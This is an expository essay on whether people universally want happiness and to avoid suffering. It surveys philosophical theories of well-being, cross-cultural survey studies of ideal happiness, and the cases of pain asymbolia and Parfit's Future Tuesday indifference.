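# Do people universally want happiness and freedom from suffering? Preference-satisfaction accounts of well-being and their limits

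## What it means to want happiness for yourself

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is what makes a life good for the person living it. It also concerns economists, psychologists and lawyers, because helping someone requires some idea of what would make them better off. Nearly everyone seems to want happiness and to want not to suffer, and some thinkers have concluded from this that happiness is what is good for people. Others, including many economists, hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whatever that is. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) argued that society should leave adults free to pursue their own good in their own way. All of these views fit badly with people in despair, who may want nothing, or want to suffer or die.

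What is good for a person can differ from what is morally good. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a student, Korva, who loves meat and comes to believe that factory farming is wrong. If she dismisses the thought, she goes on eating meat and feels good about her life. If she gives up meat, she enjoys her meals less, grows distant from her family and loses some of her health. If the moral case against factory farming is sound, the vegetarian life is morally better, but the meat-eating life is still better for Korva. People can want many things besides their own well-being, so Korva might knowingly choose the life that is worse for her.

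### Three things called happiness

In one sense, happiness is feeling good over weeks and years, which includes enjoying things, being pleased about them, and being in good spirits. Mill and the earlier reformer Jeremy Bentham used the word roughly this way, to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Researchers measure it by prompting people at random moments to rate how they feel. Philosophers dispute whether every pleasure counts. Eating a cracker is mildly pleasant, but it seems odd to say that each bite makes anyone happier. Some philosophers therefore identify happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, which is closer to the opposite of depression than to the opposite of discomfort.

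Life satisfaction is a judgement that one's life is going well. Surveys assess it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". This judgement can differ from how a person feels. In one standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), a suffering artist is wretched much of the time but cares little about that and wholeheartedly affirms her life. In another, a cancer patient is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before because he is grateful for what he still has, even though he believes he is worse off.

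The third sense comes from Aristotle. His word *eudaimonia* is usually translated as "happiness", though "flourishing" is closer. It means a life of virtuous activity, or more broadly a life that fulfils human capacities. A contented couch potato may feel fine and be satisfied with his life, but he is not flourishing. To call someone happy in Aristotle's sense is to judge how good their life is, whereas saying that they feel good or are satisfied only describes their state of mind.

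Confusing these senses leads people to argue when they don't disagree. If a psychologist reports that one population is happier than another, meaning more satisfied, and a critic objects that happiness requires achievement and knowledge, both may be right. The claim that everyone wants to be happy also depends on which sense is meant. If happiness means flourishing, the claim is close to a truism, because it says only that people want their lives to go well. If happiness means feeling good, it is a claim about human psychology that could be false, and this is the claim worth testing. From here on, "happiness" without qualification therefore means feeling good over time.

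### Pain and suffering

To suffer is to have an unpleasant feeling and to wish, while it lasts, that it would stop. Pain often involves both, but not always. Heathwood describes someone who gets brief, intense headaches but is not unhappy, having learned not to become wrapped up in them. Pain that a person does not mind is not suffering, and grief, shame or loneliness can be suffering without any bodily pain. The wish need not be sophisticated, so infants and animals can suffer on this definition.

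Everyday English uses "suffer" more loosely, as when a team suffers a defeat or a building suffers damage. Some philosophers also hold that a person suffers whenever something seriously disrupts their ability to act or flourish, even if they feel nothing. The claim that everybody wants to avoid suffering is about experience, so the relevant meaning is the narrower one, in which suffering must be felt.

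Even if we define suffering as experience that a person minds, someone can still want to suffer. A man who thinks he deserves punishment can hate each minute of it, wish in that minute that it were over, and yet want, on the whole, to go through with it.

### Wanting

Wanting usually involves several things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Tea also seems to her like a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. On the most widely held view, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On a rival view, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in getting it. A patient whose brain injury has removed the capacity to act but not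 the capacity to be pleased could still want things on the second view, but not on the first.

People want some things for their own sake and others as means. Hardly anyone would want to visit the dentist if it did nothing for their teeth. Heathwood tests whether something is good in itself by imagining someone who gets it without any of its usual effects, such as a lottery winner who at once loses every penny, and considering whether it still seems to be a benefit. A similar test for wants is whether the person would still want the thing without those effects. A salesman who wants to be cheerful only because cheerfulness sells cars would stop wanting it if it no longer helped him sell them. Most people would presumably want to feel good even if nothing further came of it.

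Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. People can likewise want their own happiness for their own sake or for someone else's. A father who tries to stay happy only so that his children will not worry wants his happiness for their sake. To want happiness for yourself, in the full sense, is to want it as an end and for your own sake.

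A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. Logicians write A ≻ B when a person ranks A above B, and A ∼ B when the person is indifferent between them. A person need not have a ranking for every pair of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A ranking also leaves out the reasons for it. Two people may both prefer a pleasant evening to a dull one, one for the pleasure and the other because rested people work better.

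One can find out what someone prefers by asking them or by watching what they choose, but the answers do not always match. A householder may say in a survey that she would pay for a cleaner river and then refuse when the bill comes. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone that far, but choice appeals to them because it is easier to observe than a feeling.

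Choice can still mislead, because people choose things that don't attract them. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. Someone who has worked indoors all morning longs for a walk in the country, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and they reluctantly go to sit with him instead. They wanted to make the visit in the sense that they freely chose it, which Heathwood calls behavioural desire, but they felt no genuine attraction to it. He argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being. Suppose two friends are down to the last slice of pizza, and one of them craves it but says she is full and never regrets the lie. She plainly gave something up, and a theory based on attraction can explain why. A theory based on choice implies that she did best for herself, because she got what she most wanted.

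Heathwood remarks that the fact that choice is easier to measure is no evidence that it is the right thing to measure. So choosing a life of hardship does not prove that a person likes hardship, and a person may sincerely report wanting happiness but seldom act on that desire.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families.

- **Hedonism** is the view that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain or suffering is bad for them. The more pleasure a life holds, allowing for how intense it is and how long it lasts, and the less pain, the better the life.
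- **The preference-satisfaction theory**, or desire theory, is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled. A preference is fulfilled when the thing the person wanted actually happens, whether or not a feeling of satisfaction comes with it.
- **Objective-list theory** is the view that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Aristotle's account of flourishing belongs to this family.

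Marta, an invented example, is a retired surveyor who spends ten years writing a history of her village. Above all, she wants the villagers to read it. They tell her they have, and she is delighted, but nobody has got past the preface, and she dies without finding out. She learns an enormous amount about the village, but values most of it only as material for the book. She also has a loyal friend whose visits don't matter much to her.

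A hedonist adds up Marta's pleasures, including her delight at the villagers' compliments, and subtracts her aches and bad days. To the hedonist, it makes no difference that the compliments were lies, because Marta never felt the effects. A preference-satisfaction theorist concludes that her life went worse than she believed, because what she most wanted never happened. An objective-list theorist counts her knowledge and friendship as good for her, even though she was lukewarm about both. Marta's case is designed to make the theories disagree, but in ordinary life they often agree. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on any plausible account.

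### Five claims

The remark that everyone wants to be happy can stand for a modest observation or for something much stronger. Five claims are easy to run together:

1. Almost everyone wants some happiness and little suffering.
2. Everyone wants as much happiness as possible.
3. Happiness is all that anyone ultimately wants.
4. Happiness is good for people because they want it.
5. Others should leave people to pursue what they want.

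Each can be true while the next is false.

Suppose Ines is cheerful on most days and dreads serious illness. A friend offers her a job in a sunnier town, where she agrees she would be happier. She turns it down because she is already happy enough and would rather see her apprentices qualify. If everyone were like Ines, everyone would want some happiness and little suffering, but nobody would want as much happiness as possible. We would need surveys to find out whether real people are like her.

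Even if everyone wants as much happiness as they can get, they might also want other things for their own sake. Heathwood does not believe in an afterlife but wants the human species to continue after Heathwood's own death, so the wish cannot rest on any pleasure that the species' survival will bring. The thought of its survival may be pleasant now, but a false belief that the species will survive could give the same pleasure without fulfilling the wish. Psychological hedonism is the claim that everyone ultimately wants only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. It is a claim about motives, separate from the hedonism that says what is good for people.

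Even if psychological hedonism is true and everyone wants happiness, their wanting it may not be what makes it good. Happiness could be good for people because of how it feels, and it would then be good even for someone who had lost all desire for it through illness. Hedonists about well-being hold this view, and they take pleasure to be valuable whether or not anyone values it. Otherwise, as the Happier Lives Institute points out, their view would become a kind of desire theory. Or people may want happiness because they see that it is good. Aristotle thought that desire follows opinion in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats his remark as a serious objection to desire theories in general.

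This gap is a problem for a popular argument that only pleasure is good for people because people want only pleasure. Heathwood notes that the argument also needs the premise that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for that person. That premise is the core of the preference-satisfaction theory, so a hedonist who relies on it has adopted a rival view.

Even if happiness is good for people precisely because they want it, it doesn't follow that others should leave them alone. A burglar's happiness may be good for him, but householders may still lock him out because he harms others. Interference can also be justified by a theory of this kind when only the person's own good is at stake. Heathwood's hiker Audie, hot and out of water, badly wants to drink from a stream that, unknown to her, contains parasites that will give her weeks of cramps and nausea. A companion who snatches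 the bottle away frustrates her present want but spares her many later miseries that she would want even more to avoid. A theory that measures Audie's good by her wants can therefore imply that the companion's act is better for her. Whether the companion has any right to do it depends on one's view of liberty.

A highly elitist view of well-being is also consistent with a strictly liberal view of interference. Someone may believe that opera is good for people who cannot stand it, and also that nobody may ever force them to attend a performance. These beliefs are consistent because a theory of what is good for people does not by itself determine what anyone may do to them. On some readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is close to Mill's position.

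## How many people say they want to be happy, and how much

Researchers can test directly whether almost everyone wants some happiness and little suffering, and whether everyone wants as much happiness as possible. Psychologists have mostly done this by asking people in many countries what level of happiness would be ideal. People can say they want to be happy without giving anything up, so economists have also asked them to choose between more happiness and more of something else, such as money, health or a better life for their children.

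### How happy people would like to be

The psychologist Ed Diener asked people in dozens of countries to rate how important happiness was to them, and most rated it very highly. These ratings don't measure how much happiness people want, since someone can consider happiness very important and still want only a moderate amount of it.

Later researchers asked how much happiness people want. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) report that 97% of about 13,000 people in 49 countries put the ideal level of happiness at "a little happy" or higher, but only about 15% put it at the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale and did not wish to be happier. At face value, nearly everyone wants some happiness, but most people do not want the greatest possible amount.

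The strength of this evidence depends on what participants were asked. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a short set of statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". Participants rated how well each statement described themselves and how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with it. Ratings ran from 1 (not at all) through 3 ("a little") to 9 ("exactly").

People's idea of a perfect person can differ from what they want for themselves. One respondent might think that a perfect person would always be striving to improve and so would never be quite satisfied. He would give a low rating, even if he would love to feel satisfied himself. Another might think that a perfect person would be content, but have no great wish to be like that. Krys and colleagues treat the ratings as each person's own ideal level of happiness, but the ratings are better evidence of what people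 admire than of what they want.

The statements also concern life satisfaction and contain little about feeling good. The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes respondents who think a perfect person would be only slightly satisfied. The other 3% is roughly 390 people, and nobody can tell from the ratings how many of them want no happiness and how many misread an unusual instruction.

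The 15% may be too low for a different reason. Cultures differ in how willing people are to choose the ends of a scale, whatever the topic. A respondent who never gives the top score will not give it when rating how satisfied a perfect person would be.

Ideals varied a good deal between countries. *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that more than 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland set an ideal above "very happy", while 70% in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan set one below it. Krys and colleagues added older data from Diener, in which 7,167 people answered a similar question, bringing the total to 61 countries. Ideals were higher in countries that are more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"). Countries with high ideals also tend to have satisfied citizens, but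 a correlation of about 0.5 between WEIRDness and ideals remained after the researchers controlled for actual satisfaction. Latin Americans, for example, are about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but set lower ideals.

Krys and colleagues suggest that a mild climate and few natural threats leave north-western Europeans free to idealise happiness. This explanation is much more speculative than the pattern itself, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. Some people also think that great happiness brings bad luck or makes a person selfish, and these beliefs are more common outside the West.

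Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people for their ideal amounts of several good things, including happiness, pleasure, freedom, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life. According to APS, the average ideal in a first survey of 2,392 people in nine countries and territories was 70% to 80% of the maximum. It was lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, where philosophical traditions are more holistic and treat life as a changing mixture of opposites. It was higher in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The researchers then surveyed 6,874 people in 27 countries and found the same pattern. Collectivism does not explain the difference, because Indonesia and the Philippines, which put the group before the individual but are not holistic in this sense, had some of the highest ideals.

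Oddly, people stopped at about three-quarters for everything. Someone might turn down extra pleasure for fear of becoming lazy, but it is harder to see why they would turn down extra intelligence. People may like moderation in general, and Bain compares the results to Aristotle's golden mean. Or many people may find three-quarters a sensible place to put a mark on any scale. If so, we can learn little about happiness in particular from the average, though it would still be surprising if most people actually wanted the maximum.

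Bain also says that the vast majority of people want more happiness than sadness but do not want to remove sadness altogether. A widow may not want to stop grieving for her husband, even though it hurts.

Comparing countries is also difficult because people may not understand questions about happiness in the same way. Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness around the world*, gave two happiness scales to 15,368 people in 63 countries. On the American scale, people judge whether they are more or less happy than their peers, and on the Japanese scale, whether they are just as happy as the people around them. Answers to the American items were more consistent with each other in countries culturally close to the United States. Both scales were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East. Most respondents were students, and the average age was about 22, so these problems might be larger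 among older or less educated people. A low ideal level of happiness in Nigeria may partly reflect a question that doesn't fit Nigerian ideas of happiness well.

### A happy life or another kind of good life

People might want happiness but want something else more. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2020) asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life, one full of interesting and varied experience. The happy life was the most popular, chosen by 49.7% to 69.9% of people depending on the country, so about 30% to 50% preferred one of the other two.

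They may still want happiness, since someone who has to choose between two good things can want both. Each option also combined several qualities. *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, a later survey of 707 Swedes that borrowed Oishi's descriptions, describes the happy life as "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" and the rich life as eventful, dramatic and surprising. A cautious person might choose the happy life for its stability, and an adventurous person might reject it as dull, even if both care equally about feeling good.

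Krys and colleagues cite surveys by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts the values of whole societies into seven broad orientations. The one that covers pleasure and enjoying life came second from last, well behind equality and concern for others. But respondents were rating what guides their lives, and people may enjoy themselves a great deal without treating enjoyment as a guiding principle.

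### Choosing what brings less happiness

If everyone wanted as much happiness as possible, nobody would choose the option they expected to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone sample, and 633 students at Cornell University.

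In one scenario, respondents compared two jobs that were otherwise almost the same. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights. The other paid $140,000 but involved unusual hours and only about six hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose. Depending on the version, the happiness question was about life satisfaction, happiness with life as a whole, or happiness in a typical week.

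Across all scenarios, the choice matched the happiness forecast 83% of the time. When the two differed, it was usually in a consistent direction. The table gives some examples. The students' figures exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Respondents | Chose against their forecast | Opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 12% expected sleep to make them happier but chose income | 1% |
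| Sleep or income | US adults by telephone | 7% expected sleep to make them happier but chose income | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Cornell students | 23% expected sleep to make them happier but chose income | 1% |
| Interest or practical career | Cornell students | 35% expected the interest to make them happier but chose the career | 3% |
| Sociable or selective college | Cornell students | 22% expected the sociable college to make them happier but chose the selective one | 3% |
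| Concert or duty | Denver patients | 12% expected the duty to make them happier but chose the concert | 7% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell students | 3% expected the apple to make them happier but chose the orange | 2% |

Carelessness alone would not produce differences as lopsided as 12% against 1%. The choice between an apple and an orange served as a check. Little besides enjoyment is at stake in it, so choices and forecasts should agree, and they did.

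The telephone survey asked respondents which job would give them a happier life as a whole, so their answers should have included any happiness that the higher pay would bring later. Anyone who expected the better-paid job to make them happier in the end should have named it in answer to both questions, but 7% did not. Their answers count against the view that people always seek the most happiness and choose the better-paid job because it would bring more happiness later.

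Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives, such as their health, social life and sense of purpose. They then used statistical models to test how well the forecasts explained the students' choices. The student's own happiness was by far the best single predictor, and alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios. The other eleven together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status still helped predict choices after allowing for the student's own happiness.

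These results fit the idea that people want happiness and also want other things for their own sake. How often the two conflict depends heavily on the scenarios. Benjamin and colleagues deliberately wrote some early scenarios in which happiness might not be the only consideration, so the 17% mismatch rate is not an estimate of how often people choose against their own happiness in ordinary life. But they based four later scenarios on important decisions that students had listed from their own lives, and in those the rate ranged from 17% to 38%.

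Asking the same person both questions might also have prompted them to look for a difference. When the researchers asked some people only about choice and others only about happiness, the average gap between the two shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The wording of the happiness question also mattered. In the Denver survey, 11% of answers were mismatches when the question was about life satisfaction, compared with 17% when it was about happiness. So people's choices track their judgement that life is going well more closely than they track feeling good.

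In every scenario that offered more money, the money led some respondents to choose an option other than the one they expected to make them happiest. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, propose a model in which people overestimate how much satisfaction extra income will bring and therefore give it too much weight in their decisions. Such people would be pursuing satisfaction but misjudging how to get it. This could explain a lot of overwork, but it cannot fully explain the sleep and income results, because those respondents chose the money even though they expected it to make them less happy.

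### Happiness against health, income and career

In the job scenario, the options differed modestly in happiness. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, offered much starker choices to about 6,500 people in the United Kingdom and a similar number in the United States. Each respondent compared two lives, one high in happiness and low in something else, and the other the reverse. In one pair, the first person feels satisfied with life but lacks the money to get by, while the second has enough money but does not feel satisfied.

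The researchers defined happiness in three ways, as life satisfaction, daily mood, or the sense that one's activities are worthwhile. They paired each with income, health, having children, career and education, and gave each respondent five of the fifteen pairs. Respondents said which life they would choose and which was better, and the two answers differed little.

Respondents preferred happiness to income, children, career and education by wide margins, whichever definition of happiness the researchers used. Health was the exception, with about three in five choosing it over happiness. The preference for happiness was strongest when it meant daily mood. Dolan writes in LSE Business Review that only about 15% of respondents doubted the credibility of any given scenario, and that the health scenarios were no less credible than the others.

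Most people would take happiness over enough money to live on, while many students would give up some happiness for a practical career. The amount of happiness at stake explains much of the difference. Adler and colleagues asked people to choose between a happy life and an unhappy one, whereas a student choosing a career may expect to be fairly happy either way. Ines, the invented character who turned down a job in a sunnier town because she was already happy enough, would probably not have accepted a miserable life in exchange for her apprentices' success.

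The health result is also hard to interpret. The description of the healthy life said that it was unhappy, so respondents who took it literally were giving up good feelings for health. But illness suggests pain, fear and early death, and it is difficult to imagine a sick person staying in a good mood throughout, so some of the three in five may have been trying to avoid suffering.

### What a little more happiness is worth

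*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of happiness with other goods. Its estimates come from 896 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who weighed 126 "aspects" of life against one another. The aspects came from a list of more than 2,000 and included happiness, health, money, friendships, status and trust in the courts. The 896 respondents made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each. An earlier abstract gives 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, but the estimates use only the people who answered for all 126 aspects.

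The method has four steps.

1. A respondent rates three aspects of their life over the past year, from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").
2. The respondent then sees pairs of those aspects, each with a small change of 1 to 8 points from their own rating, and chooses one change. Usually both changes are improvements or both are losses.
3. The researchers infer how much a point of one aspect is worth to the respondent compared with a point of another.
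4. They estimate the typical value of each aspect, and how much people differ about it, and set the average aspect at 1.

Suppose a survey respondent, Ana, rates how happy she feels at 58 and her family's happiness at 68. She can have either six more points of her own happiness or two more points of her family's. If she chooses her family, a point of their happiness is worth more than three times as much to her as a point of her own. Repeating the choice with different numbers narrows down the ratio.

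People are inconsistent, so the researchers estimate the probability of each choice. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the values of a point of each aspect and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes on offer, the probability of choosing the first is

P = Φ[(ln *M*₁ − ln *M*₂ + ln(Δ₁/Δ₂)) / σ].

Φ converts a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. σ is larger for people who choose less consistently. If Ana valued her own points and her family's equally and her σ were 1, she would choose her own six points about 86% of the time. If she valued her family's points three times as much as her own, she would choose each option half the time. People who choose consistently have more influence on the results because their choices are more informative.

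Economists call *M* the marginal utility of an aspect, which is how much a little more of it is worth to a person given what they already have. Clean water has a low marginal utility for someone with a working tap, although they could not live without it. Similarly, a low marginal utility for happiness would show that people would rather have a little more of something else than a little more happiness, not that they could do without happiness.

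Benjamin and colleagues found that people valued the standard survey measures of happiness and life satisfaction at 1.6 to 2 times the average aspect of well-being. Parents valued their children's health at about 67 times the average, by far the highest figure. The rest of the top ten concerned family or loved ones, including a partner's health, the health of parents and siblings, and the survival of the people who matter most. Financial security and the respondent's own health also ranked high, while status and public matters such as trust in the courts were near the bottom. In their newest abstract, the researchers conclude that people value "family, money, and health" most, and that happiness, life satisfaction and meaning are all important.

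Happiness appears in the top ten, but it is mostly other people's happiness. Children being able to live happy lives came fifth, and "the happiness of you and your family" came eighth. The researchers told respondents to assume that only the aspect they were considering would change and everything else in their lives would stay the same. A mother who follows this instruction and chooses her child's health cannot be choosing it for the happiness it will bring her, because she is assuming that her own happiness won't change. In effect, the question tests whether she wants her child's health for its own sake. Some respondents probably couldn't follow the instruction, since few parents can picture a healthier child without also picturing their own relief.

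Respondents seem to have cared more about avoiding suffering than these happiness figures suggest. Benjamin and colleagues list the absence of worry among the most highly valued aspects that theories of well-being have tended to miss. They also asked about sadness and anxiety. Women valued freedom from anxiety more than men did, and unemployed people valued it more than people in work. Groups differed little otherwise. Men and women valued nearly everything else alike, and income and education made no systematic difference.

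People differed unusually little in how much they valued happiness. The researchers express this disagreement as a factor, where 2 means that about two-thirds of people value an aspect at between half and twice the typical amount. For the standard happiness and satisfaction measures, the factor ranged from 1.84 to 2.59, among the lowest of all 126 aspects. It is therefore uncommon to care about happiness much less than other people do. This is better evidence for a nearly universal wish for happiness than a high average, which could also occur if half the population cared passionately and the rest hardly at all.

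It still cannot show that everyone wants to be happy. The equations assume that each person puts some positive value on more happiness, however small. The instructions in Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"*, likewise tell respondents that a higher rating is better "for most people". Someone who wanted to be less happy would look in the results like someone who valued happiness very little or chose at random.

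A "point" might also mean different things for different aspects: five points might be a large improvement in health but a trivial one in status. When the researchers instead compared changes that would move a respondent equally far up the range of other people's ratings, the order of the aspects hardly changed. That order also matched answers to simpler questions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of how important each aspect was and 0.93 with ratings of how much people would give up for it.

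### Whether the answers are honest, and whose they are

All of these choices are hypothetical, so a respondent who chooses sleep over $60,000 gives up no money. Benjamin and colleagues cite experiments with beef steaks in which people overstated how much they would pay when no money changed hands, but were about right on how much more they would pay for one steak than another. This is somewhat reassuring, because their method also depends on comparisons. But raising a child's health by five points while everything else stays the same is much harder to imagine than buying a steak, and there is no market in which to check people's answers.

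People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Few parents would tell a researcher that they would rather be richer than have healthy children. To estimate this effect, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents how likely someone would be to play down their desire for each aspect because openly wanting it might look bad. Aspects that people would be embarrassed to want, such as earning more than their neighbours, had lower values, but embarrassment accounted for only about 15% of the variation between aspects. Adjusting for it left the ranking of aspects mostly the same.

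It is unclear whether this bias makes people overstate or understate how much they want to be happy. In the United States, wanting to be happy is respectable, so respondents might exaggerate it. Wanting to be happy at the expense of one's family is less respectable, so they might also understate how important happiness is to them. In Japan, where people may worry that their own happiness will trouble others, respondents might play it down. If so, some of the difference between countries reflects what people think is acceptable to say, and their private wishes are more alike than their stated ideals.

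The samples also leave people out. Adler and colleagues surveyed many members of the public, but only in Britain and America. The students in the 2012 research all attended one selective university, and they chose the better-paid job against their own forecasts more often than the Denver patients or the telephone sample did. The 896 people in the 2025 research were more likely than other Americans to be under 50, to have been to college and to have no work besides online tasks. They had also completed a long series of questionnaires, earning $4.50 for the first and $1.50 for each one after that. People who accept such pay may need money more than most, so the results could overstate how much people value financial security, though richer and poorer respondents valued it about equally.

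Any people who don't want happiness, or who want to suffer, are the most likely to be missing from these surveys. Answering several hundred questions for small payments takes energy and some interest in being paid, and a severely depressed person may have neither. Researchers who want to know whether such people exist therefore have to look for them specifically.

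## People who seem to want suffering or to avoid happiness

The people who seem most likely to want suffering, or not to want happiness, include some neurological patients, depressed students, people who injure themselves, and people who think happiness is dangerous. Whether any of them are exceptions depends partly on what suffering is, because on one account nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop.

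### Whether it is true by definition

Philosophers have two main views of what makes an experience unpleasant. On the attitude view, an experience is unpleasant because the person dislikes it, or wants it to stop, while having it. On the feeling view, unpleasantness is a quality of the experience itself, and the dislike is a response to it. The essay *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* distinguishes two versions of the feeling view. In one, every unpleasant experience contains the same distinctive feeling. In the other, unpleasantness is a tone that very different feelings can share, much as loudness is an aspect of a sound rather than a separate sound.

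Both views have difficulties. Nausea, migraine and a pinprick feel so different that it is hard to identify a feeling they share. The attitude view easily explains why they belong together, since people dislike all of them. But it seems to get the explanation backwards. Most people would say they want a migraine to stop because it is unpleasant, whereas on the attitude view it is unpleasant because they want it to stop.

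If the attitude view is right, "nobody wants to suffer" is true by definition in one sense, because an experience that the person was happy to continue would not be suffering. This guarantees very little, because someone who thinks he deserves punishment can hate it and still want it to go on. The definition also doesn't rule out wanting today to suffer tomorrow, even if tomorrow the person will want the suffering to stop.

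If the feeling view is right, the claim is not true by definition even in that limited sense. Someone could have the unpleasant feeling without minding it, or could like it. We would have to look to find out whether such people exist.

### Pain that people do not mind

Pain asymbolia is an obvious case to consider. This rare condition usually follows damage to the insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain's outer layer. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. When they hurt one patient's palm, she laughed, said that it hurt, and stretched the hand further towards the examiner. Another patient, in 1937, told doctors that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". These patients differ from people with congenital analgesia, who cannot feel pain at all, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* explains.

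The most careful tests date from 1988. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes how Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda tested six patients who reacted weakly or not at all to pain anywhere on the body. The patients were alert and cooperative, and had no dementia or psychiatric history. The doctors pricked and pinched them, applied heat, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, and pretended they were about to slap them or put a needle in their eyes. The patients hardly flinched. Some laughed, and none became angry.

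Berthier's team gave three of the six patients an electric current and measured when it first became painful and when it became intolerable. The patients first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference the team did not count as significant. But the gap between first feeling pain and being unable to stand it was more than 600% larger in the patients. They seemed to notice pain at about the usual point but not to care about it.

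On the attitude view, these patients have pain but do not suffer from it, so they are not exceptions. On the feeling view, whether they are exceptions depends on what the brain damage has taken away, and philosophers disagree about that. Nikola Grahek, whose book brought the condition to philosophers' attention, thought the patients' pain lacks its usual painfulness. If so, they have no unpleasant feeling to mind. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. This would explain why they ignore a needle coming towards the eye, which has not hurt them yet. It would also allow their pain to be as unpleasant as anyone's, in which case they feel the unpleasantness but are indifferent to it. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, rejects both accounts. According to Griffith and Kind, he thinks the patients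 have lost both the painfulness and the caring.

The patients are a real exception to the feeling view only if Klein's account is right, and the clinical evidence is too weak to establish that account. Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. Many of the patients had trouble understanding or producing speech. The patient who agreed that a prick hurt was answering a leading question, and she added that she did not know what it was and that perhaps her heart hurt. Two patients in a 1948 report insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood.

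Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no language problems and did describe their experiences as pain. Anyone whose pain had changed so strangely might struggle to describe it, and doctors may have misdiagnosed the few patients who never reported pain. They also note that people who have had morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein admit that such people are "very, very high on morphine", but there are many more of them than there are patients with asymbolia. It seems fairly likely that people can feel pain without minding it, even if the asymbolia cases don't show this.

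None of this shows that anybody wants to suffer. People with asymbolia are indifferent to pain and, apart from an occasional patient who offers a hand for more, do not seek it out.

### Future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with a much stranger indifference to some of his own suffering. The man cares a great deal about his pleasures and pains, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose in advance between mild pain on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony.

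On Tuesday the man will want his agony to stop, so even on the attitude view he will suffer. His case therefore shows that even if everyone who suffers wants their present suffering to end, it does not follow that people want to avoid future suffering. Almost everybody does want to avoid it, but this is a fact about human beings that could have been otherwise. Some people come fairly close to the indifferent man. A drinker on a Friday night may care very little about Saturday's hangover, though unlike Parfit's man he would presumably avoid it if he could do so without giving anything up.

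Parfit thought the man's preferences were plainly irrational even if he was well informed and consistent. Sharon Street argued in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that the man looks much less irrational once we imagine his life in detail, which we can do in two ways.

Suppose first that his attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he does not care about the operation without anaesthetic that he has scheduled for the next day, but on Tuesday he is desperate to cancel it. Before each Tuesday he plans ways to make sure the pain goes ahead, and on the day he tries to undo those plans. It is almost as though somebody else takes over his body once a week, and he is cruel to that person the rest of the time.

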